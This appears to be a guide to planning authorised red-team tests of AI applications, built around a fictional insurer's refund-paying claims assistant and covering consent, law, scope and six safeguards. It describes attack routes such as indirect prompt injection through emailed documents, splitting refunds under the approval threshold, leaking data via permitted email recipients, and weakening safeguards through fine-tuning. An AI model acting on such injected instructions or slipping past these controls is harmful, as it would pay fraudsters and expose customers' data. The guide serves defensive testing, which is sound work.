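# Planning authorised red-team tests of AI applications

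## What a red-team test plan for an AI application contains

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system, with permission, to learn how a real attacker would fare against it. An AI application is a product built around one or more AI models, together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users. Examples include a customer-service chatbot and an assistant that reads and pays invoices. The red team (the people authorised to attack) needs a written plan because its attacks could be crimes without permission, and the system may hold real customers' data and money.

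The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines red teaming as a check, from the attacker's side, on whether an organisation's countermeasures and its "response structure" work. Because the response structure includes people and procedures as well as software, the test plan needs to cover who sees the alert, who may switch the application off, and how long that takes.

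### Red teaming and neighbouring kinds of test

A red team starts from a harm and tests whether an attacker with a particular aim could cause it by any route the rules permit, and whether the defenders would stop the attack or at least notice it. Three similar practices have different goals. A penetration tester looks for a technical way into a system, such as an unpatched server or a login page that accepts forged credentials. A researcher runs a benchmark to measure how a model performs on a fixed set of inputs, usually to compare it with other models or with its own previous version. A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, but has little say over which parts they examine or when.

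AI red teaming overlaps with other kinds of testing. It grew out of conventional security red teaming, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, and a red team will use a penetration tester's methods wherever they help. Benchmarking is more easily confused with red teaming, because people use the same name for automated scans that send a stored library of hostile inputs to a model and count how many get through. The institute treats such scans as preparation for manual work. They produce many false positives, which an expert has to check by hand, and on their own they measure only the risk from individual inputs. The risk to the whole application depends on what it does with the model's output, so a product can be insecure even if the supplier has tested the model thoroughly.

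### The claims assistant and its parts

A fictional insurer runs a claims assistant. The assistant reads documents that customers email in, searches the insurer's policy texts, looks up customer records, sends replies and pays refunds of up to €500. It is an agent because it takes actions through tools as well as producing text.

The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Most companies use a model that another organisation developed, either inside their own systems or over a network connection. System instructions, which the developers write and customers normally do not see, set out the assistant's task and what it must not do. Retrieval fetches passages from a document store, here the policy texts, and gives them to the model with the customer's question. Tools are functions the model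 can call to look up a record, send an email or pay a refund. Memory carries information from one exchange to the next. Filters inspect the model's input or output and block what they recognise as harmful.

A planner needs this inventory because an attacker could get in through any part of the application, and most parts can also hold a control, meaning a safeguard that prevents, detects or limits harm. The tools need the closest review. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that plug-ins with excessive privileges leave a system highly vulnerable to manipulation. An attacker who takes control of the claims assistant, for example, may get a payment, rather than just the bad text that a model without tools would produce.

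The insurer has put six controls around the assistant.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Input filter | Inspects incoming messages and documents before the model reads them | Attacks that the filter does not recognise |
| C2 Per-customer access check | Lets the assistant open only the record of the customer whose claim it is handling | What the assistant then does with that record |
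| C3 Human approval | Holds every refund above €200 until a person approves it | Refunds of €200 or less |
| C4 List of permitted recipients | Blocks email to any address that is not on the list | The content of email to addresses that are on it |
| C5 Alert on unusual tool use | Warns the defenders when the assistant uses its tools in an abnormal pattern | Harm done before somebody reads the alert |
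| C6 Memory wipe | Clears the assistant's memory after each session | Anything that happens within one session |

A planner starts looking for tests in the right-hand column. Three refunds of €200 add up to more than the €500 limit on a single refund, but under C3 no person reviews any of them. Whether anyone would notice depends largely on C5, so a plan that tests C3 but not C5 leaves out the more important part of the refund process.

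### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the application gives the model the developers' instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved passages as one continuous text, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat only the developers' part as instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a document, email or web page that the model reads later, so the user may be an innocent employee who wanted a summary. The claims assistant is constantly exposed to indirect injection because it reads documents from strangers. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its rules forbid. The two overlap, and an attacker may use one to achieve the other, but they need separate test cases because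 the tester examines what the model wrote for a jailbreak and must also examine what the tools did for an injection against an agent.

### Different answers to the same input

Ordinary software normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so testers can run a test once, have a developer fix any fault, and run it again to check the repair. A language model usually chooses each next fragment of text by a weighted random draw among likely candidates, so the same emailed document can lead to a refusal in the morning and a refund in the afternoon. The application's behaviour can also change when somebody edits the policy texts or the supplier updates the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that an attack that failed during the exercise may therefore succeed later in live use, and that one that succeeded may not work again.

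Suppose one type of malicious document triggers a wrongful refund on one attempt in twenty. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing no problem and may well record that the control works. A criminal who sends a hundred such documents can expect about five refunds.

The plan therefore has to specify things that an ordinary test plan can leave implicit. The institute asks the team to define clear criteria for a successful attack, set the number of repetitions accordingly, and log the conditions and result of each run. For the claims assistant, the conditions would include the model version, the system instructions in use and the retrieved documents. Fixes also need repeated testing, because one clean run may be luck.

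A second difficulty is that an attacker can word the same request in endless ways, so no team can try them all. The institute recommends focusing tests on the actual risks and asking people who know the business what those are. For an insurer, that means asking claims handlers and insurance lawyers as well as security engineers.

### The documents and the decisions they record

A plan is usually a small set of documents. For a modest exercise, they may fit in a few pages of one file, but someone still has to make each of the decisions below and put their name to it.

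| Document | Decision it records |
|---|---|
| Proposal and approval | Whether to test at all, for what purpose, with which people and at what cost |
| Contract with outside testers, if there are any | How they handle confidential material, whether they may subcontract, who bears the cost if something breaks |
| System description | Which parts the application has, who supplies each one, and how information flows between them |
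| Scope and rules of engagement | Which targets and methods the team may use, and which acts the organisation prohibits |
| Ranked scenarios | Which harms matter most, and so which tests come first |
| Test cases | What counts as a successful attack, how many attempts to make, what evidence to keep |
| Traceability matrix | Which control each test checks, and which controls no test checks |
| Escalation flow and stop conditions | When testing halts, who may restart it, and who must hear of a serious flaw at once |
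| Reports and improvement plan | What the organisation will repair, in what order, and which remaining risk a named person accepts |

The team should complete every row except the last before the first attempt. For the last row, it should still reserve the time and the people in advance. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that the planning step cover everything from preparing the environment to the follow-up after repairs. This is sound advice because a team that has not booked a retest will struggle to get one when the release date is close.

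The escalation flow is easy to neglect because most organisations already have an incident procedure, which the institute allows them to reuse. The institute also wants the parties to agree beforehand on the likely damage, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the remedies if something fails. It raises the possibility of a real attack during the exercise, which a general incident procedure may not cover. If the red team sets off C5 several dozen times in a day, an alert caused by a real intruder will look like another test.

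### Two published procedures

Version 1.10 of the Japanese guide, dated 31 March 2025, divides the work into 15 steps under three headings. In steps 1 to 5, planning and preparation, the organisation decides to launch a red team, finds the budget and people (including outside testers if needed), writes the plan, prepares the test environment and confirms the escalation flow. It sets the scope, including how much the testers may know about the system, in step 3. In steps 6 to 10, the attack stage, the team develops risk scenarios, turns them into attack scenarios, carries these out, keeps records and closes the exercise. Closing is a separate step in which the team announces that the attacks are over, asks for its temporary accounts to be removed and has any relaxed defences restored. In steps 11 to 15, the team and the application's managers analyse the results, write a results report and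 a final report, carry out an improvement plan and later check that the repairs hold.

Those 15 steps describe a full exercise before release. The institute also advises red teaming at intervals afterwards, for instance when the developers change the system instructions, the model or the security measures. For these later exercises, the team can pick the steps it needs.

The two reports are separate because different people write them. The attack planner, whom the institute wants to be independent of the application's managers, writes the results report: what the team tried, why it judged an attack successful, and whether the operators noticed. The manager responsible for developing and providing the application then writes the final report, which adds the business impact and possible fixes and goes to senior management if necessary. The manager is better placed to assess the business impact,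 since a red team rarely knows what a wrongful refund costs the firm. But this also means that executives read a version written by the person whose product failed. An insurer could easily guard against bias by attaching the unedited results report to the final one.

The annex to the guide benefits from a practical trial. The Japan AI Safety Institute ran a red-team exercise on an application with retrieval and added what it learned to the detailed instructions. The sample documents are for a chatbot that uses a company's internal business data, so a planner whose application moves money will have to add a good deal about payments and approvals.

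The second procedure comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP (2025) had already announced a GenAI Red Teaming Guide in January of that year, and its GenAI Red Teaming Manual followed in 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes its eight phases:

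1. Planning and scoping, in which the team sets objectives, assembles its skills and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting, in which testers gather intelligence about the target's design, behaviour and defences.
3. Surface mapping, which charts every point where somebody could reach or influence the system, and sets known threats against that map to produce a test plan.
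4. Exploitation, the attacks themselves, grouped by the kind of harm at which each one aims.
5. Persistence and escalation, which examines whether a compromise outlasts one session and whether an attacker can push the system into restricted actions.
6. Post-exploitation and impact, which measures what data leaked, how far the damage spreads and how severe it is.
7. Evaluation and reporting, with reproducible scores such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the harmful outcome.
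8. Post-engagement and remediation, in which the team pairs each confirmed attack with a means of detecting it and turns successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun whenever the software changes.

The Japanese procedure follows an organisation's decisions and paperwork, while the OWASP phases follow an attacker's progress from reconnaissance to impact. For the claims assistant, the Japanese steps show the insurer who must approve what before anyone sends a test document. The OWASP phases are better for finding missing tests. For example, the persistence phase points to C6, which a team that thinks in single conversations could easily forget. The last phase is relevant to C5, because it gives the defenders (the blue team) something to add to their monitoring after each successful attack. There is little dispute about the basic order of work. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI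 security testing* likewise puts objectives and scope first, then an understanding of the system, then threats, attack scenarios, execution and risk assessment.

It is unclear whether version 1.0 of the manual is final. On 1 July 2026 NeuralTrust called it a draft that was open for public comment. The project's page, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists "Version 1.0" without a draft label, but has no notice that the comment period has ended or that OWASP has approved a final text. A planner who follows the manual should record the version and date of the copy in the plan, since the phases could still change.

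### The unfinished ISO specification

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. According to its scope, it will give guidance for all types of AI system, covering terminology, risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, reporting, and the place of red teaming in a system's life cycle. Its methods will align where appropriate with ISO/IEC 29119, the existing series on software testing.

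Part 7 is not yet available as a standard. ISO and IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, which marks a new entry in a committee's work programme. In late August 2026 the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work item (AWI). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which builds on Part 7, covers the quality of generative systems that take text and return text. It is at the same stage, though its working group has prepared a draft. The general overview in the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), came out in November 2025. An insurer that hires testers now can cite that overview in the contract, or the Japanese guide by its version number, but it cannot yet ask anyone to conform to Part 7.

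## Getting authority to test

An organisation can permit attacks only on what it controls. The insurer controls the claims assistant's instructions, its refund limits and most of its safeguards. However, it probably rents the model, runs the software on a cloud company's computers, sends email through another firm and stores customer records over which the customers have legal rights. The other owners have to agree to any testing of their parts. A tester who goes ahead without their agreement may commit an offence, even if a client ordered and paid for the work.

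The UK's main computer-crime statute, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, protects computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and no consent to it from somebody who does. Consent must therefore come from the right owner and cover the kind of access involved. A model provider that lets the insurer send customers' questions to its model has not obviously consented to several hundred attempts to make the model break its rules.

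### Whose consent each layer needs

The insurer can authorise tests of the application itself. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's procedure, the application's manager or the security department writes the proposal, and senior management decides whether to approve it. The approval should come from the legal entity that owns the assistant, which in an insurance group may not be the company that sells the policies.

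Whose permission the insurer needs to test the model depends on where the model runs. If the insurer runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) on its own machines, the attacks reach nobody else's computers, and the developer's licence is the main outside document to check. If the insurer reaches the model over a network connection, every hostile input goes to the provider. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a testing firm's guide, divides the defensive work: the provider secures its network and the endpoints that receive requests, while the customer protects its access keys, handles the model's output safely and monitors use. The guide does not discuss consent, but this division helps show whose consent is needed. The insurer can decide alone to test what its software does with a bad answer,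 but it needs the provider's written permission to attack the provider's endpoints. Prompt injections and jailbreaks sent through the assistant are harder to classify, because they travel as ordinary requests but may break the provider's usage policy.

The cloud company that hosts the assistant owns the machines, which other customers may share, so the test needs its consent. Its published testing rules usually give enough consent for attacks on the insurer's own deployment. Any test that goes beyond those rules needs a letter of permission from the company.

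Planners are most likely to miss an owner when the application connects to other software. The claims assistant can send email and pay refunds, so a successful attack may reach systems owned by an email service or a payment company. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants people who know the interfaces to join the exercise if it could affect other systems. These people are also the most likely to know who owns each system. Each outside owner should confirm in writing what testing it will accept. A payment company also needs advance notice, since its staff may mistake a series of unusual refunds for fraud.

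Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the insurer does not normally need each customer's consent to use their personal data in a test, but it does need a legal ground, such as its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. It also needs a written contract with any outside firm that processes the data on its behalf. Its data protection officer should review both the legal ground and the contract. Using invented customer records avoids most of the problem, but a successful attack could still expose a real one. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide from a company that runs bug bounties, notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach. It suggests that a comprehensive written authorisation may help to distinguish testing from a breach, but the insurer should still ask its lawyers what it would have to report.

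### What providers' terms allow

For some years, the large cloud companies have let customers run penetration tests on their own deployments without asking first. Their conditions generally prohibit attacking shared infrastructure or other customers, and flooding a service with traffic to knock it offline.

Model providers have been less open. A customer who breaks a usage policy also breaks the terms of service, and the provider can close the account or take legal action. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (the large general models on which others build products) gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection, and that developers' policies often discouraged such work. The paper covered independent research, and a paying customer who tests its own product is better placed to negotiate. But the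 customer also has more to lose, because the live claims assistant may stop working if the provider closes the insurer's account during the test.

The insurer should therefore write to the model provider before the test, naming the account, the dates and the types of attack, and ask for a written reply. It should also save a dated copy of the terms in force during the test, because providers revise them. If the insurer gets the model through a cloud company's catalogue, it may have to comply with both the cloud company's terms and the model developer's.

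After a refusal, the team can still replace the model with a simple script that asks for a wrongful refund or tries to email a stranger, and see whether the access check (C2), the human approval (C3), the recipient list (C4) and the alert (C5) work properly. This tests much of what protects the money, but not how easily an attacker could manipulate the real model.

### What the written authorisation contains

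The signatory needs power to bind the company, and the testers should ask for proof. In the UK, since section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, an organisation commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. A head of claims who orders an attack on a supplier's system could therefore make the insurer guilty, even if the board knew nothing.

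Suppose the insurer hires a testing firm in London and rents its model from an American company. Its authorisation could read as follows.

| Item | Entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Signatory | The chief operating officer, with the board's delegation of authority attached |
| Testers | Three named employees of the testing firm, and the network addresses from which they will connect |
| Targets | The systems and accounts in an annex, and no others |
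| Dates | 2 to 13 November 2026, on working days from 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Permitted methods | Direct and indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks, attempts to obtain wrongful refunds; no flooding and no attacks on suppliers' own systems |
| Data handling | Invented records only; a tester who sees a real one stops reading, notes the time and tells the insurer the same day |
| Liability | The insurer bears the cost of damage from work within these terms, and the firm bears the cost of work outside them |
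| Subcontracting | None |
| Emergency contacts | Two people on each side, with telephone numbers that work throughout the test |
| Withdrawal of consent | Either of the insurer's contacts may end the test by telephone, with immediate effect; written confirmation follows |

Several of these entries follow the Japan AI Safety Institute's advice on contracts with outside testers. The institute also recommends audits where necessary and suggests a clause on indemnity or disclaimers. With an indemnity, the insurer can promise to pay the testing firm's costs if a supplier sues, but it cannot promise that the firm won't be prosecuted.

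The entry on methods must also specify how far a tester may take a successful attack. Schellman encourages clients to let testers show the full impact of a weakness within the agreed scope, which is good advice for persuading executives to pay for repairs. For the claims assistant, though, somebody must decide beforehand whether the tester stops once the assistant has prepared a wrongful refund or lets the payment go through. Any money sent should go to a bank account the insurer owns.

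There needs to be a clear rule for withdrawing authorisation, because any testing after withdrawal is unauthorised. Suppliers can also withdraw their consent, so the insurer's contacts need the power to remove one target while the rest of the test continues. The conditions for removing a target belong in the plan's safe limits.

### When a tester goes too far

Suppose that on 6 November one of the three testers finds that a hostile document makes the assistant reveal its access key for the email service. The authorisation covers that discovery. To show how bad the flaw is, the tester then uses the key to look around the email company's system, which neither the insurer nor the email company agreed to.

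In the UK, the tester has probably committed the basic offence under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which requires an attempt to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten years under section 3 if the person also means to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. The Act has no general defence for well-meaning research. The tester should have recorded that the assistant had exposed the key, reported it and gone no further.

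The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or five in aggravated cases, and companies that suffer sufficient loss can also sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A tester who uses a key to enter a database that is off limits therefore exceeds authorised access.

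A jailbreak is a harder case because the tester uses an account the provider has opened to the insurer, but obtains text the provider's policy forbids. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can mark an area as off limits, or whether contracts and policies can as well. A planner should get a letter from the provider authorising the test, which would remove most of the doubt, rather than rely on a favourable answer to that question.

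In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported in 2026. This helps testers, but the policy applies only to that department, so a company can still sue and a state can still prosecute under its own law.

In December 2025, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to change the law to add a statutory defence, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. In February 2026, an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed a compulsory review of whether one was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May, the government included the reform in a planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes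 King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, provided the bill delivers a clear defence covering vulnerability research and threat intelligence. But people briefed on the proposals told The Record that the protection was so narrow that most researchers would be no better off. The insurer's testers should plan on written consent whichever forecast proves right.

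### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a public promise by a company not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. It is mainly for researchers who have no contract with the company, so the insurer's testers do not need one from the insurer, but one from the model provider might help them.

The argument for extending safe harbours to AI research is based as much on the threat of losing access as on the threat of legal action. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws, while Congress encourages protection for conventional security research. A speaker in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* added that researchers fear hurting their chances of a job at these companies,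 and that the companies give explicit permission only to people they select for access programmes. The speaker proposed that companies voluntarily commit to protecting clearly defined good-faith research.

Several companies already make such promises for ordinary security research. GitHub says it will not sue, prosecute or report people for accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as testing solely for a security flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to improve security. That definition fits a test of whether the claims assistant leaks records, but it fits a jailbreak that produces abusive text less well, because bad output may not be a security flaw.

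HackerOne (2026) tried to close that gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt to authorise research on their AI systems. According to CyberScoop, the framework extends to AI safety research and unintended behaviour and outputs. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework because its business depends on outside researchers, but the confusion it describes is real.

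The most serious weakness of these promises is that each binds only the company that makes it. If a researcher testing one product reaches a supplier's system, the supplier has promised nothing. GitHub partly addresses this by not sharing even anonymous details of a report with an affected third party until that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher. A company may also worry that criminals will claim good faith afterwards. Definitions like IBM's reduce that risk because they cover what the person did as well as what they say they intended, but the company still judges its own critics. Advocates of legislation can fairly object that the companies that choose not to make these promises may well be the ones whose products most need outside testing.

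### Material that is unlawful even in a test

No private consent can authorise a tester to create material that the criminal law bans outright. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing such images is already illegal in the UK when an AI model generates them. Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce this material, or exposes them to significant legal risk, so developers cannot find out when their safeguards fail.

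The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) sets out a "technology testing defence" as ministers proposed it in November 2025. The Secretary of State may authorise testers and make regulations that give them a defence. Besides child sexual abuse material, the defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. Each authorisation may carry conditions and fees, and the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw it. Regulations may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to breach the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but they need not vote on who is authorised to test. The government argued that the technology and the list of testers would change too quickly for primary legislation.

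The UK government says the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. The government's May factsheet describes the testing defence as a power that ministers have yet to use to authorise particular organisations. Under section 255, most of the Act takes effect only on a date the government appoints. In July, the law firm DWF told police forces in *Crime and Policing Act* that parts of the Act still depended on further regulations. It is unclear whether ministers have since made any for the testing defence. A company should assume that it has no protection until it holds its own authorisation.

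A related offence in the same Act, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is relevant to anyone who modifies models. It makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create these images, with up to five years in prison. The official text still marked the section as not in force. The accused has a defence if they prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

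US federal law also prohibits producing or knowingly possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. As of 2025, Congress had enacted no defence for red teams comparable to the British power. A team that works in both countries should exclude such tests and have lawyers confirm the legal position before anyone proposes including them.

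An insurer has no business reason to generate this material, so it loses little by excluding it from tests of the claims assistant. It can ask the model provider what evidence it has about its safeguards. If a test produces any by accident, the tester should stop, make no copies and call the insurer's legal department, which needs to have agreed the next steps beforehand.

### The consents the insurer needs

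The insurer's one-page list names everyone who must sign or reply before 2 November, and what the team will do without that reply.

| Who must agree | What the agreement covers | Form | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's chief operating officer | The whole exercise, including attacks on controls C1 to C6 | Signed authorisation | No test |
| Testing firm | Named testers, data handling, liability and no subcontracting | Signed contract | No test |
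| Insurer's data protection officer | Review of the legal ground for using data and of the firm's data contract | Written opinion | No access to systems that hold real records |
| Model provider | Injection and jailbreak attempts from one named account on the agreed dates | Written reply and a saved copy of the terms | Replace the model with a script and test the controls around it |
| Cloud host | Attacks on the insurer's own deployment | Saved copy of its testing rules; a letter for anything beyond them | Run the test on the insurer's own machines |
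| Email service | Hostile test documents and attempts to get past the recipient list (C4) | Written reply | Use an internal mail server with no outside connection |
| Payment company | Test refunds to an account that the insurer owns | Written reply with a named fraud contact | Use a payment simulator |
| Suppliers of the record system and policy store, if outside firms run them | Invented customer records and planted documents | Written reply | Use local copies with invented contents, if the licences permit |

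The insurer should write to the model provider and the payment company first, because their answers determine how much of the test can use the real system. If one supplier replies late, the team can still start on time as long as it leaves that supplier's systems out of the test until the reply arrives.

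## Setting the scope

The insurer's authorisation refers to an annex of systems and accounts that the testers may attack. Setting the scope means filling in that annex and deciding how much the testers know beforehand, where they work and how far they go to prove a weakness. Planners do better to begin with the decision that somebody will make from the results, because they can then see which missing result would matter. Often they begin instead with a list of the application's parts and ask which ones they have the resources to test.

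### The decision the test informs

After a test, an organisation can release the application (or leave it running), restrict what it may do, fix a control first, or accept a remaining risk. Suppose the insurer's chief operating officer must decide by 11 December 2026 whether the claims assistant may keep paying refunds of up to €200 and sending email without a person's approval.

| Possible decision | What the officer needs to know | What the scope must include |
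|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant as it is | Whether an outsider can get money or another customer's data past all six controls | The whole route from the customer's email to the payment and the reply |
| Restrict it by requiring approval for every refund | Whether human approval would stop the wrongful refunds that the €200 threshold lets through | C3 with the threshold at zero as well as at €200 |
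| Fix a control first | Which control failed, and at what point | Logs from each control, and separate tests of the doubtful ones |
| Accept the remaining risk | How much an attacker could take before anybody noticed | C5 and the people who read its alerts |

The officer does not need to know whether the assistant can write a rude poem, so the team can leave that test out. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team also recommends starting from the possible impact, based on what the application can do and where people use it.

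Developers of very capable models can use a more formal version of this method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from a safety case, a detailed analysis of why the safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level. The red team identifies the key assumptions in that analysis and looks for counterexamples. The insurer can do this on one page. Its argument for paying small refunds without approval probably assumes that staff read C5's alerts within an hour or so. The team should test any assumption that would change the officer's decision if it were false.

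### The whole application or one component

The Japan AI Safety Institute says a first exercise before release should cover the whole application, though it accepts separate tests of components or layers if the application is large. For later exercises, it suggests testing the subsystems in turn and then evaluating the whole. The planner starts by getting the system and network diagrams and tracing where the model's output goes. A manipulated model can mislead someone who reads its output on a screen, and if other software turns that output into database queries or commands, the manipulation may damage that software too.

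*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teams should test AI applications as systems, because attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it is an AI component. It draws on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team would normally agree its scope, or scanning for ordinary software flaws. The review covers only published work, and commercial testers publish little of their client work, so the division may be less sharp in practice.

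Sinha and colleagues also point out that safe components can make an unsafe system. For example, C2 lets the claims assistant open the record of the customer whose claim it is handling, and C4 lets it email a repair garage on the list of permitted recipients. If a hostile document causes the assistant to send that customer's bank details to the garage, the data leaks even though both controls worked as designed. Proper controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts. A model that anybody can manipulate would do much less harm if the payment tool paid only into the bank account already on the customer's record.

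Microsoft's cases support testing the parts of an application that contain no AI. In one case, the flaw was in an outdated third-party component, and questioning the model would not have revealed it. Microsoft's red team also warns that results from testing the model alone may not apply to the live application that customers use.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose an even wider scope, with system-level red teaming at every stage from the first idea to retirement, including asking whether the problem needs AI at all. That is too much for a two-week test, but at the first planning meeting the insurer could follow one of their suggestions and ask the people responsible what the assistant must never be allowed to do.

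These three works base their argument on cases, experience and the literature. None runs both kinds of test on the same application and counts the flaws each one finds. The argument is still convincing for an agent, because the harm happens in its tools.

### When to test the model by itself

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways to attack a model without going through the product. An attacker may use the developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, to weaken the model's safeguards. Or the attacker may steal the trained parameters and remove the safeguards altogether. A filter around the product stops neither attack. The problem is worse for open-weight models because, as Sinha and colleagues note, attackers have full access to the model and the developer cannot repair it after release. A developer deciding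 whether to publish a model therefore needs tests of the model itself.

Majumdar and colleagues treat the two levels as complementary. Model tests find the limits of what a model can do, uncover unexpected capabilities, and reveal risks before they appear in deployment. They can also save work, because a weakness in a model may affect every application that uses it.

Some people also have a broader objection to the systems view. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that modelling its testing on cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction. Majumdar and colleagues also favour borrowing from cybersecurity, but concede that its methods may not transfer fully to applications that behave probabilistically.

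The insurer has a practical reason to run a few tests on the model as well. If every hostile document fails, the team cannot tell whether the model resisted or C1 blocked the documents before the model read them. If C1 blocked them all, the insurer depends on one filter. The team could find out in a day or so by repeating a sample of the tests in a test copy with C1 switched off.

### What the testers know beforehand

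In a black-box test, the testers start with no inside knowledge. In a white-box test they receive the design, and in a grey-box test they receive part of it. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers black-box testing closest to a real outsider's position. White-box testing can check more of the countermeasures, because testers can tailor each attack to the defences they know about.

Giving testers more information is usually better because their time is limited. The insurer's testers have ten working days, while a criminal may have months. If they spend four days working out which tools the assistant can call, the insurer has paid for facts its developers could have supplied in an hour. A black-box test, which withholds such information, is still worth running when the decision depends on how much an outsider could discover or how soon the defenders would notice the attempt.

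A plan can mix these approaches by component and by test case. The insurer's testers could receive the system instructions and the list of tools but treat the rented model as a black box. One tester could start without any documents, to see how much an ordinary customer might learn.

### Where the testing takes place

Tests in production face the real defences, data and traffic, so their results need the least interpretation. But hostile inputs can slow the service and disturb its countermeasures, and they may leave the application worse than before if it learns from its users. A staging environment, which is a copy for testing under conditions close to production, lets the team attack harder. A development environment suits early tests of a single part while the developers are still changing it.

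The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that test results outside production may differ from results in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more generally that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in new and more complex ones. Majumdar and colleagues note that real users often behave differently from what developers expected. A clean result in staging is therefore weaker evidence than a clean result in production, even if the two copies of the application match.

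The team could attack a staging copy of the claims assistant and then compare its settings with those of the live assistant. The team could also send the live assistant a few harmless documents that C1 should block. If C1 lets one through, the staging results for that filter no longer apply to production.

### Access points and assumed attackers

An access point is where an attack enters. The institute lists three typical ones: the internet, an office or development site belonging to the organisation or a contractor, and the data centre. The possible attackers differ for each. An attack over the internet may come from a stranger or from an employee posing as one, who would know enough to justify a white-box test. An attacker in the office may be a member of staff, a developer or an outsider who has got through the firewall. In the data centre, the planner has to consider administrators with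 special privileges.

At this stage the plan only needs to list candidate access points and attackers, since the team will choose them for each test when it writes the scenarios. The insurer should list at least the customer who emails a document, the garage that sends an invoice, and the employee who can edit the policy texts. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, but an employee who can edit the policy texts can feed text to the model that bypasses any filter on customers' email.

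If an access point is too difficult or costly to test, the institute allows a desk review or a simulation. The insurer could, for instance, review the data-centre administrators' access rights on paper.

### How much proof to require

The institute asks planners to set a confirmation level, which is how far testers must go to establish a weakness. Testers can point out that an attack might succeed, provide evidence that it is likely to, or confirm that it does. The plan can set a different level for each part of the application.

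| Level | What the testers would show for a wrongful refund | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Possible weakness | The payment plug-in is a version with a published flaw | The repair is cheap, or the licence or the load on the system makes an attack unsuitable |
| Evidence of likely success | The assistant issues a wrongful payment order, and a simulator accepts it | The officer needs to decide whether to restrict refunds |
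| Confirmed success | Money arrives in a bank account that the insurer owns | Somebody disputes that the payment would go through, or the test covers the payment company's checks |

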